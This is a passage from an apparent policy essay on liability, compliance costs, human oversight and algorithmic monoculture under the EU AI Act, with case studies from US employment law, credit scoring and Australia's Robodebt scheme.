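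If she sues for negligence anyway, she must typically prove that the bank or vendor was at fault, that she suffered a loss, and that the fault caused the loss. The firms she is suing hold the evidence of fault and causation. The main objection to relying on liability is that without a log she may have no case, however badly the model worked.

A supporter of liability could answer that courts can give firms a reason to keep records by assuming the worst about any firm that has none. That might work well for large banks, which go to court often, but it does less for a firm that expects never to face a claim. The European Commission tried to write a version of this approach into law.

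### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, after concluding in an earlier report that AI posed specific problems for existing liability rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let national courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption of causality, under which a court would assume a causal link unless the defendant disproved it. Unlike the disclosure rules, the rules on the burden of proof covered all AI, not only high-risk systems (EU Law Analysis, 2023).

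The presumption was narrower than its name suggests. The applicant would still have had to show fault, for example that the bank had breached a duty of care under the AI Act. The court could then have presumed that this fault influenced the model's output, if that was likely in the circumstances. She would also have had to prove that the output caused her loss, according to the European Parliament's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)*. If the bank had defied a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court could also have presumed the fault.

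The directive would therefore have relied on the duties that apply before harm occurs rather than replaced them. Claimants could have used a breach of the AI Act to establish fault, and a court order to hand over a log is useless if no log was kept. The directive also would not have helped people who did not know that an AI system had harmed them.

The proposed AI Liability Directive never became law. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised the EU's approach to AI at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, said that the directive would have led to fragmented rules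 across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). A study for the European Parliament had raised the same concern in 2024, but recommended a broader regulation on software liability. The Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

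The EU did adopt a companion law, the new Product Liability Directive, in October 2024, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes. It makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. But it covers only injury and damage to property or data, so it offers little to someone who was wrongly refused a loan.

IPWatchdog saw the directive's withdrawal as a sign of continuing tension between the technology lobby and consumer advocates. Anyone who thinks liability makes advance duties unnecessary has reason to want claimants to be able to prove their cases, and the directive was the EU's main attempt to help them.

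### What the duties cost

Administrative cost favours liability. Lawsuits cost nothing until there is a dispute, while every provider pays for an advance duty. How much this matters depends on the size of the bill. The most quoted European figures go back to a study that the Commission ordered, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues. They estimated the annual cost of five requirements for a single AI system that cost €170,000 to develop:

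| Requirement | Annual cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Record-keeping and human oversight make up €12,154 of it. The estimate includes staff time, new hires, and data and services from outside the firm. Renda and colleagues expected the cost to fall to €18,629 by 2025, after allowing for learning over time and for work that a careful firm would do anyway.

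The Act also requires providers to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for ensuring that their products comply. The study estimated that a firm without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Certification by an outside body would cost another €16,800 to €23,000 per system, although providers of credit-scoring models can assess their own compliance. Renda and colleagues left out external legal advice and consultancy because these costs vary so much between firms.

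These are rough estimates. The study used standard time allowances for administrative tasks and, because the Act did not yet exist, took the requirements from a 2020 policy paper. For the certification paperwork, it borrowed an estimate of 150 hours for documenting a laptop. One expert told the researchers that a small medical device company might spend €10,000 to €30,000 on documentation and internal testing, compared with the study's estimate of €4,800 for the paperwork alone. But the study's assumption of €300 an hour for outside audits is almost the same rate as the €2,390 a day that the certification firm BSI (2025) charges to assess a quality management system under the Act.

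The best-known figure in the debate comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours lighter rules. It calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. Renda and colleagues estimated far less for the EU in 2025, at €347 million to €726 million. CEPS, which led Renda's study, explained the gap in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The think tank had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI, even though the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and had made no allowance for work that firms already do. CEPS is right about both errors, although the 10% is itself an assumption.

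The think tank's estimate for small firms is easier to defend. It put the cost of one high-risk product at up to €400,000 for a business that needs a quality management system, which is roughly the top of the study's range for set-up plus a year's maintenance. That would be a tenth of annual revenue for a vendor with a turnover of €4 million. The Commission left the cost of a quality management system out of its impact assessment. Its staff said that most AI companies already had one and that including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), but a start-up without one would still have to pay for it. Industry groups have since produced higher estimates. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put costs at €300,000 a year for operation, over €200,000 for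 certification and €100,000 for personnel.

The complaint about uniform duties is therefore strongest for small operators. The €29,277 would come to about €98 per applicant for a credit union that built its own model and scored 300 applicants a year, but about one cent per applicant for a bank that scored three million.

Liability can also burden firms that nobody sues. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argued in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2009) that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, and that this risk can discourage firms from innovating or entering a market. They concluded that it can be worthwhile to gather information about risks in advance and base safety standards on it. There is some sign in Europe that liability discourages firms. In a 2020 survey that the Commission cited when it proposed the liability directive, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but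 hadn't yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496*. The survey measures firms' concerns, which may differ from what actually stops them from adopting AI.

### The reasons for the 2026 delay, and the objections

The EU accepted part of the argument about cost when it amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the amending regulation's recitals, collected in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the late arrival of standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected, and keeping the original date would have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". Without a standard, a provider has to work out what an adequate log looks like, and may have to rebuild it when the standard arrives. That supports the claim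 that early rules can be wasteful, but it is a reason to postpone the duties rather than to rely on liability.

The regulation also eased the burden on smaller firms. It offers simplified documentation to small mid-caps on the grounds that they grow and innovate faster than small and medium-sized firms but have similar trouble with administration. A company that outgrew the smaller category would otherwise suddenly face the rules for large enterprises. It also lets all small and medium-sized firms set up a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for microenterprises. This could reduce the largest single cost in the 2021 study.

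Some member states cared most about certainty. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark and Ireland supported fixed new dates. But Denmark objected to postponing the official guidance along with the rules, and asked for the guidance at least six months before the rules applied. Estonia wanted the drafters to specify which "implementation challenges" they meant.

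Digital rights groups opposed the delay itself, and the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about it in a joint opinion in January 2026. One objection is that the later date lets more systems qualify for the exemption for systems already on the market. Another is that the EU postponed the duties less than a year after it withdrew the liability directive. If a bank refuses an applicant in early 2027, she can't count on the logs that the Act would have required, unless financial services law already makes the bank keep them. She also won't have the directive's help in proving her case without them.

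## The case that these duties produce paperwork and misplaced blame

Digital rights groups opposed the delay because they wanted the duties in force. Other critics want just as much protection but doubt that logs, documentation and human oversight provide it. They argue that organisations can satisfy such rules with documents that change nothing, that the named overseer takes the blame for a system she couldn't control, and that her presence makes a bad system look acceptable.

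### Symbolic compliance

Symbolic compliance means adopting policies, offices or documents that signal obedience to a law without changing the behaviour it regulates. A bank would be complying symbolically if it wrote an oversight policy for its credit model and appointed a credit officer as overseer, but gave her 400 refusals a day to approve, too many to review properly. The written policy could still satisfy an inspector who asked to see it.

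In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, starting in the early 1980s. Auditors can't watch most of what an organisation does, so they check its internal system of checks. This gives the organisation a reason to focus on work that leaves a record auditors can check. An AI provider, for example, could focus on producing signed and dated test reports, whether or not the tests were any good.

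In an article for The Independent, Power accepted that business and the public sector need demanding audits to prevent fraud and waste, but he objected that the UK had let a narrow kind of audit displace more public, local and face-to-face accountability. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) revisits three criticisms of his work: that it centred on the UK, picked cases by their outcome, and lacked a theory of the underlying mechanism. He has since proposed a model of how audit trails form, which addresses the last criticism. The choice of cases matters more here, because examples of audits that went wrong can't show how often audits go wrong.

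Better evidence comes from US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman. Many set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and disciplinary policies, although some gave the offices no real authority. Employers in effect helped to write the standard that courts applied to them. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that judges increasingly treated the mere presence of such structures as a sign that the employer hadn't discriminated.

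Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, examined how judges' treatment of employers' policies related to case outcomes. For a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, trained law students recorded whether the judge had examined each policy or simply relied on its existence. In a case from 2000, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing. The court acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the company because "any reasonable policy will do".

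Each policy that a judge relied on without examining it was associated with about two-thirds lower odds that the employee would win anything. For a policy that the judge examined and found adequate, the odds were about 70% lower, so an unexamined policy helped the employer almost as much as one found adequate.

A judge could choose the winner first and cite the policy afterwards, so these figures don't prove that the policies decided the cases. Krieger and colleagues tested for this by comparing opinions by the same judge, and the pattern held. It also held in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where judges aren't allowed to draw inferences against the employee. That makes deliberate bias an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. But judges may look less closely at policies when the employee's case is weak for other reasons.

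The AI Act gives organisations less freedom than the Civil Rights Act did, because it lists what the documentation must contain. Symbolic compliance is most likely where the AI Act lets the provider decide, as it does with most log fields and the level of acceptable risk.

### How to tell real compliance from symbolic compliance

Documents alone can't show whether a control works. Knight Capital had documents describing and certifying its controls, but its router still malfunctioned. A better sign is whether a control ever changes what the organisation does. If a provider's risk assessments have never delayed, altered or stopped a model, either its models are unusually safe or the assessments are a formality.

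The same ambiguity affects human oversight. Some European data protection guidance treats a reviewer who almost always agrees with the system as a sign that the decision is really automated. But a credit officer who never overrides the score may be rubber-stamping it or working with a very accurate model. A bank that knows its regulator counts overrides can also easily produce some. The bank would learn more by adding a few applications with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the officer caught.

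Krieger and colleagues cite research comparing outcomes across employers. Those that had agreed goals and timetables with a federal regulator for hiring and promoting women and minorities later had more of them in management. The goals were tangible, and employers had to answer for missing them. Diversity training and diversity evaluations had little effect. The pollution planning laws seem to have reduced releases even though they required only plans, which is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument.

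Defenders of the duties also reply that even an imperfect record can help courts, journalists and auditors discover a failure. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said it had refused to promote a woman because its rules barred the employment of relatives and her husband worked there. The court compared the rules with the company's conduct and found that the company had ignored them for many men whose wives worked there, hadn't mentioned them to her until she complained, and wouldn't have broken them by promoting her. She won, partly because of the policy that was supposed to protect the employer.

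The wider sample supports this reply. Judges examined about as many policies as they accepted without examining, and they found nearly half of the examined policies inadequate. When a judge found a policy inadequate, the employee's odds of winning something were nearly 70 times higher, although the margin of error is wide. Judges presumably look hardest at policies that already seem doubtful, so the share of inadequate policies overall could be much lower.

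But the reply depends on somebody examining the record. The AI Act gives authorities access to the technical documentation on request, but not journalists or refused applicants. Regulators can also fail to notice that controls are missing, as they have under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. And if a court takes a hollow document that nobody has examined as proof of care, a claimant can be worse off than if there were no document.

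### The overseer as a "moral crumple zone"

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for an accident when they had only limited control over what the system did, and that this protects the reputation of the technology. The name refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

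Her first main case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which involved conventional automation, not machine learning. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Misled by other readings, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

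Elish's account of aviation shows how formal rules can produce the same result. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. Something similar could happen at a bank. The software company can show that it supplied an override button, the bank can show that it trained the credit officer, and the log shows that she didn't press the button.

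*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but he thinks the chief and the companies bear more responsibility because they chose to put such a system into use.

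Elish's evidence is limited to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and doesn't cover legal liability. She chose a handful of famous accidents, so her work can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to six known accidents involving massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the press reported the accidents. She suggests that operators are most exposed just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes.

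That is an argument for keeping good records. The AI Act's fines also apply to providers and deployers, not to the overseer, but her employer can still discipline her. A log that records only her name and decision makes that easier. It would protect her better if it also recorded how many cases she handled that day, what her screen displayed, and whether managers had reversed her earlier overrides. The Act doesn't require any of these details for credit scoring.

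### Oversight as a licence for bad systems

Green argues more broadly that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes from experiments on overseers that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies rely on. If he is right, the policies reassure the public without removing the danger, and agencies adopt systems they should have fixed or abandoned.

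Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about the tool's errors and biases but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since a tool can't improve sentencing unless it is allowed to change some sentences. This is slightly unfair to the court, which could consistently let scores inform sentences in general and still find that this score had made no difference. But Green's more basic point still holds, that the court responded to its doubts about the tool's quality by relying on the judge's discretion.

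Some psychological research supports the claim about reassurance. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports a growing number of studies in which people were more comfortable with AI in high-risk uses when a human was involved. They may assume that the human can explain the decision, change it or answer for it, even when she can do none of these. The article applies this to Article 14 of the AI Act and recommends that organisations first decide what the overseer is for, then design her tools, training and working conditions around that purpose.

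These studies measure attitudes, but Green's argument also requires that agencies would have rejected or improved their systems if they hadn't been able to point to an overseer. That is plausible for the Wisconsin court, which made discretion a condition of using COMPAS. It is harder to show for agencies that wanted to save money and might have bought the system anyway.

Part of Green's objection doesn't depend on error rates. Critics of facial recognition and predictive policing think these tools would be unjust even if they were accurate. He points out that better oversight would make such tools harder to oppose, because their defenders could say the errors were under control. Someone who thinks the tools are acceptable when accurate will see this as a benefit.

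### Green's alternative procedure

Green would make agencies justify a high-stakes system before they use it. The agency must produce a written report and then get it approved, in the following steps:

1. Rule out prohibited uses. Green would ban police facial recognition and predictive policing outright.
2. Assess how much discretion the decision needs. A decision that follows fixed rules needs little, while one that balances conflicting goals in an unusual case needs a lot.
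3. Assess whether the system is trustworthy. Tests on the actual task must show that it is accurate and fair, and its source code, training data and development must be transparent. The standard rises with the stakes.
4. Use these two assessments to divide the work between people and the system, as in the table below.
5. If people and the system will work together, test the combination, first with laypeople and then with practitioners in a laboratory. The agency may go ahead only if decisions improve and people can do the oversight expected of them.
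6. Plan how to monitor the oversight after launch, for instance by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities.
7. Publish the report and obtain approval. A city department could go to its council, as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must do for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as US federal agencies do when they make regulations.

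| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy system | Mostly or only people, with the system used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Trustworthy system | Mostly or only the system | Mostly or only people, with the system used where research shows a benefit |

The procedure doesn't always lead to more human involvement. If a lending decision depends only on whether the applicant will repay, and tests show the model predicts this well, the decision falls in the bottom-left cell. Green warns that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse.

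He expects the procedure to move responsibility upwards. After a wrongful arrest, people would ask why the chief adopted the system as well as why the detective trusted it. But the procedure relies on written reports and override records, so it is also open to symbolic compliance. An agency that has already chosen a vendor can write a favourable report, and a council without technical staff may approve it without proper scrutiny. Step 5 is the best protection against this, because an experiment can produce a result that the agency doesn't want. The impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act requires a lender to describe its human oversight but not to test whether it works.

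Laboratory tests may not show how people behave with real cases and a full workload. The procedure also leaves decisions with people whenever the evidence is lacking. Green himself cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than officials, so an agency that waits for proof may be keeping a worse process.

Green designed the procedure for public bodies, and a private bank has no council to approve its credit model. But the bank's financial supervisor could ask for the evidence in step 5 before the bank uses the model on applicants.

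## Does scale turn small errors into systemic harm?

A credit model that passed every test in Green's procedure would still be wrong about some applicants. Supporters of advance duties worry more about a model's mistakes than a clerk's because they think scale turns small errors into systemic harm. That claim conflates four effects: the number of decisions, the delay before anyone finds a fault, the tendency of errors to occur together, and the repeated exclusion of the same person.

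### Volume and delay

High volume alone is a weak reason for special rules, because the people who would otherwise make the decisions also make mistakes. A lender that makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes 100 errors a day. If loan officers would have got 3% of the same decisions wrong, they would have made 300 errors, so the model prevents 200 a day.

Delay explains better than scale how small errors become systemic harm. If a fault causes 100 errors a day, a lender that finds it after one day has wronged 100 people, after a week about 700, and after 90 days 9,000. A faster system does the same damage in less time, as happened at Knight Capital in 45 minutes.

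This arithmetic applies only to errors with a cause that someone can find and fix, such as a data feed that reports income in the wrong currency. Many of a credit model's mistakes have no such cause. In the data the model has, some people who would have repaid look the same as people who wouldn't, and monitoring won't separate them.

### Correlated errors

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together because the decisions share a model, data or rule. A loan officer may misjudge a self-employed applicant because of a passing lapse, but a model that makes the same error will probably repeat it with the next self-employed applicant.

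Suppose a lender makes *n* decisions, each with a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The expected number of errors is *np*, whatever the value of *r*. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is:

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent errors. The rest comes from pairs of decisions that go wrong together. Ten thousand decisions make nearly 50 million pairs, so even a tiny correlation greatly increases the variance. The table uses 10,000 decisions a day and an error rate of 1%, so the average is 100 errors a day whatever the correlation.

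| Correlation (*r*) | Standard deviation | What the lender would see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 10 | Between 70 and 130 errors on almost every day |
| 0.01 | About 100 | Few errors on many days, but more than 300 on about one day in 20 |
| 1 | About 995 | No errors on 99 days out of 100, and 10,000 on the other |

(The "one day in 20" assumes that the error rate varies from day to day as in the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated yes/no events.)

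A provider could truthfully report an average error rate of 1% in all three cases, so the average is a poor guide to how many errors occur on the worst day. Errors that occur together are easier to notice, though. A bank that wrongly refused 10,000 people in a day would soon hear about it, while 100 scattered refusals a day could continue unnoticed for years.

### Rejection by every employer

If five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants and their errors are independent, a qualified applicant who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of being rejected by all of them. If the employers share one model and apply it in the same way, the chance is 1 in 10.

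Among 100,000 qualified people who apply to all five employers, there are 50,000 wrongful rejections whether the employers make independent errors or share a model. With independent errors, about 41,000 people are wrongly rejected at least once, and only one person is wrongly rejected by all five. With a shared model, 10,000 people are wrongly rejected by all five employers, and the other 90,000 are never wrongly rejected.

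Critics call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) mentions the well-known case of Kyle Behm, who applied for job after job without success. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

Employers that use different products can still make the same mistakes if the models behind them learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this problem. If *k* models learn from separate datasets and each has a probability *q* of misjudging a particular person, the probability that they all do is *q* to the power of *k*, as with the independent employers. A shared dataset can remove that protection. If it happens to include nobody from a small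 group of qualified people, none of the models has any evidence that such people are qualified.

Suppose the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, a dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing it entirely, and a dataset of 5,000 has a less than 1% chance. They prove that in the worst case only more data will help. If the errors come from random choices during training instead, a developer can reduce the overlap by retraining on the same data with new random choices.

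Systems can also behave similarly because developers often adopt popular models and settings for convenience, as Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) point out in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers. Yet equally accurate models can give different results for the same person, so a market with more varied models needn't be less accurate.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

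Warnings about monoculture usually concern shocks, such as a recession that makes every lender's model fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse in normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm from an outside vendor. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

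The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is still better, on average, than the second choice on that list.
- The firm that chooses second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a weaker rival leaves better candidates behind.

If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, although both would hire better people, on average, if both kept their human evaluators. The proof runs roughly as follows:

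1. Suppose that one firm uses the algorithm and that it is exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. The other firm does better with its own evaluator, because if it chooses second, a fresh opinion beats the runner-up on a list that its rival has already used.
2. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the other firm does better by using it too.
3. Somewhere in between is a level of accuracy at which the other firm is indifferent. There, the algorithm gives it the same expected result as a human evaluator would against a rival with the algorithm.
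4. By the second condition, a human evaluator would give it an even better result against a rival who also used one. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm.
5. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than that, each firm strictly prefers it, and both still lose.

The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. The theorem proves only that such an algorithm exists, and a sufficiently accurate shared algorithm would improve both firms' decisions.

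Later work suggests that the loss has limits. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan describe a related bound, under which the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by following their own interests. Losing half the value would still be serious, but they expect the real gap to be much smaller outside pathological cases. These results measure only the quality of the people hired, so they don't account for the harm to someone whom every firm rejects.

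### How similar are the errors of real models?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often separate systems fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably increased the overlap. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups, so regulators who only compare error rates between groups could miss a person whom every system misjudges.

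In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models to estimate the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since overtaken by newer models. Spiro defined the error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation stayed almost the same when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

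Even so, 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, because they face the same outcomes. The models were also much less accurate than the site's human forecasters taken together, and vague forecasts raise the correlation in the same way.

Spiro also tested whether people on Metaculus had absorbed the models' biases after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Spiro detected no effect, but the test covered only 179 questions and had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

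Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a more general problem with such measurements. Earlier studies tested whether models agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. But even independent models will tend to succeed and fail together when some questions are harder than others. In a test of 72 language models on 14,042 questions, accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the apparent correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

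This doesn't show that the models are independent. Researchers have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a blind spot that every model shares looks just like a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated to one another until Jo and colleagues added models from other companies to the analysis.

When every bank has refused a borrower, the explanation affects which remedy might help her. If the banks' models share a flaw, she might do better at a bank whose model was trained on different data. If her case is hard for any model, perhaps because she has almost no credit history, she needs someone who will look at other evidence, such as her rent payments.

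### The defence of shared algorithms

Hedden and Raghavan, the latter a co-author of the 2021 theorem, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Their main reply to the worry about exclusion is that the algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared ranking also doesn't mean that every firm rejects the same people, because once the top candidate has taken a job, the next firm hires the runner-up.

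They check this with three candidates and two firms. A given candidate misses out in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one in three in both cases.

A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a particular group than 90 algorithms are to all be biased against it, but people can miss out without coming last on any firm's list. If every firm ranks a candidate second and each has a different favourite, she gets no job. Sharing an algorithm is riskier for a group if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, and safer if none has.

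Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm would keep rejecting the same people year after year. A decent algorithm changes its ranking when people gain experience or qualifications, and the decisions of a set of separate algorithms can be just as slow to change. Separate algorithms also favor people who can send out many applications, although a single simple algorithm may be easier to game.

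They take the argument about information more seriously. Several independent judgements contain more information than one, so separate algorithms can beat a single algorithm of the same quality. But a central system can combine those judgements. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates produced the best hires. Separate algorithms were close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm was further back.

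The objection they find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop exploring. If it underrates someone and nobody hires her, it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. In their simulations, separate algorithms learned more than an ordinary shared one, but a shared algorithm that combined the separate ones learned about as much and made better choices along the way. They admit that combining algorithms may be impractical because someone would first have to build them all.

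A more accurate system can increase the number of people rejected by every employer. Suppose the five employers replace their separate models, each with a 10% error rate, with a shared model that has a 5% error rate. Wrongful rejections among the 100,000 applicants fall from 50,000 to 25,000, but the number of people wrongly rejected by all five employers rises from one to 5,000. Someone who cares about the total will prefer the shared model, but someone who cares most about the worst-off applicants may not.

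A shared system is also easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on one algorithm instead of the interaction of many. If five banks use the same credit model, its vendor can fix a fault for all of them at once, instead of the same fault having to be found and fixed in five separate models. A bad update to the shared model would reach all five banks just as quickly.

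The argument about exclusion is strongest for jobs, where the number of places is roughly fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending because lenders have a limited amount of money. This is less convincing for a bank that approves everyone above a cut-off score, since it can often raise more money if it finds more good borrowers. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms exclude fewer people when every firm uses a fixed cut-off, but say that this assumes more places. The argument doesn't apply where there are no places to fill, such as when a government calculates people's debts by formula and can get any number of them wrong.

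### Robodebt: the averaging rule

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used tax records to recover supposed overpayments of social security benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme used a simple arithmetic rule rather than machine learning. The Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023), a research centre in Adelaide, described it as ordinary human decision-making applied at scale. The AI Act would probably not apply to it, but a Royal Commission examined the scheme in unusual detail, and its findings show how a faulty rule spreads.

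Under Australian law, the amount of benefit a person could receive depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services filled the gap:

1. It took the person's employment income for the year from tax data.
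2. It divided the total evenly across the year's fortnights.
3. It compared each fortnight's share with the income the person had declared.
4. If the share was higher, it invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported.
5. If they didn't prove it, it demanded repayment of the benefits linked to the supposed extra income.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. The rule would spread her A$13,000 annual income over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, so she would appear to have failed to declare A$6,500 while on benefits. An expert report for the Royal Commission, summarised by Austaxpolicy, noted that averaging is especially unreliable for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

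### Robodebt: the missing human checks

The department had matched tax data before, and had sometimes used averaging, often with the recipient's agreement. But it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacting each recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details.

The new scheme removed most of that work, because the expected savings depended on avoiding it. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the commission's report, recipients now had to disprove the debt themselves, for periods up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to push people online. Some people logged on and confirmed their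 correct annual income without any warning that the system would average it and bill them. The department also added a 10% penalty.

The remaining officers could do little to help. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistle-blower said they weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence that a recipient or employer had already supplied.

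In September 2016, the department moved from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. It had previously reviewed that many files in a year. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### Robodebt: the warnings and the cost

The department didn't lack warnings. The table gives the main ones, from the commission's overview and the extracts.

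| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 left out averaging and said that no new law was necessary |
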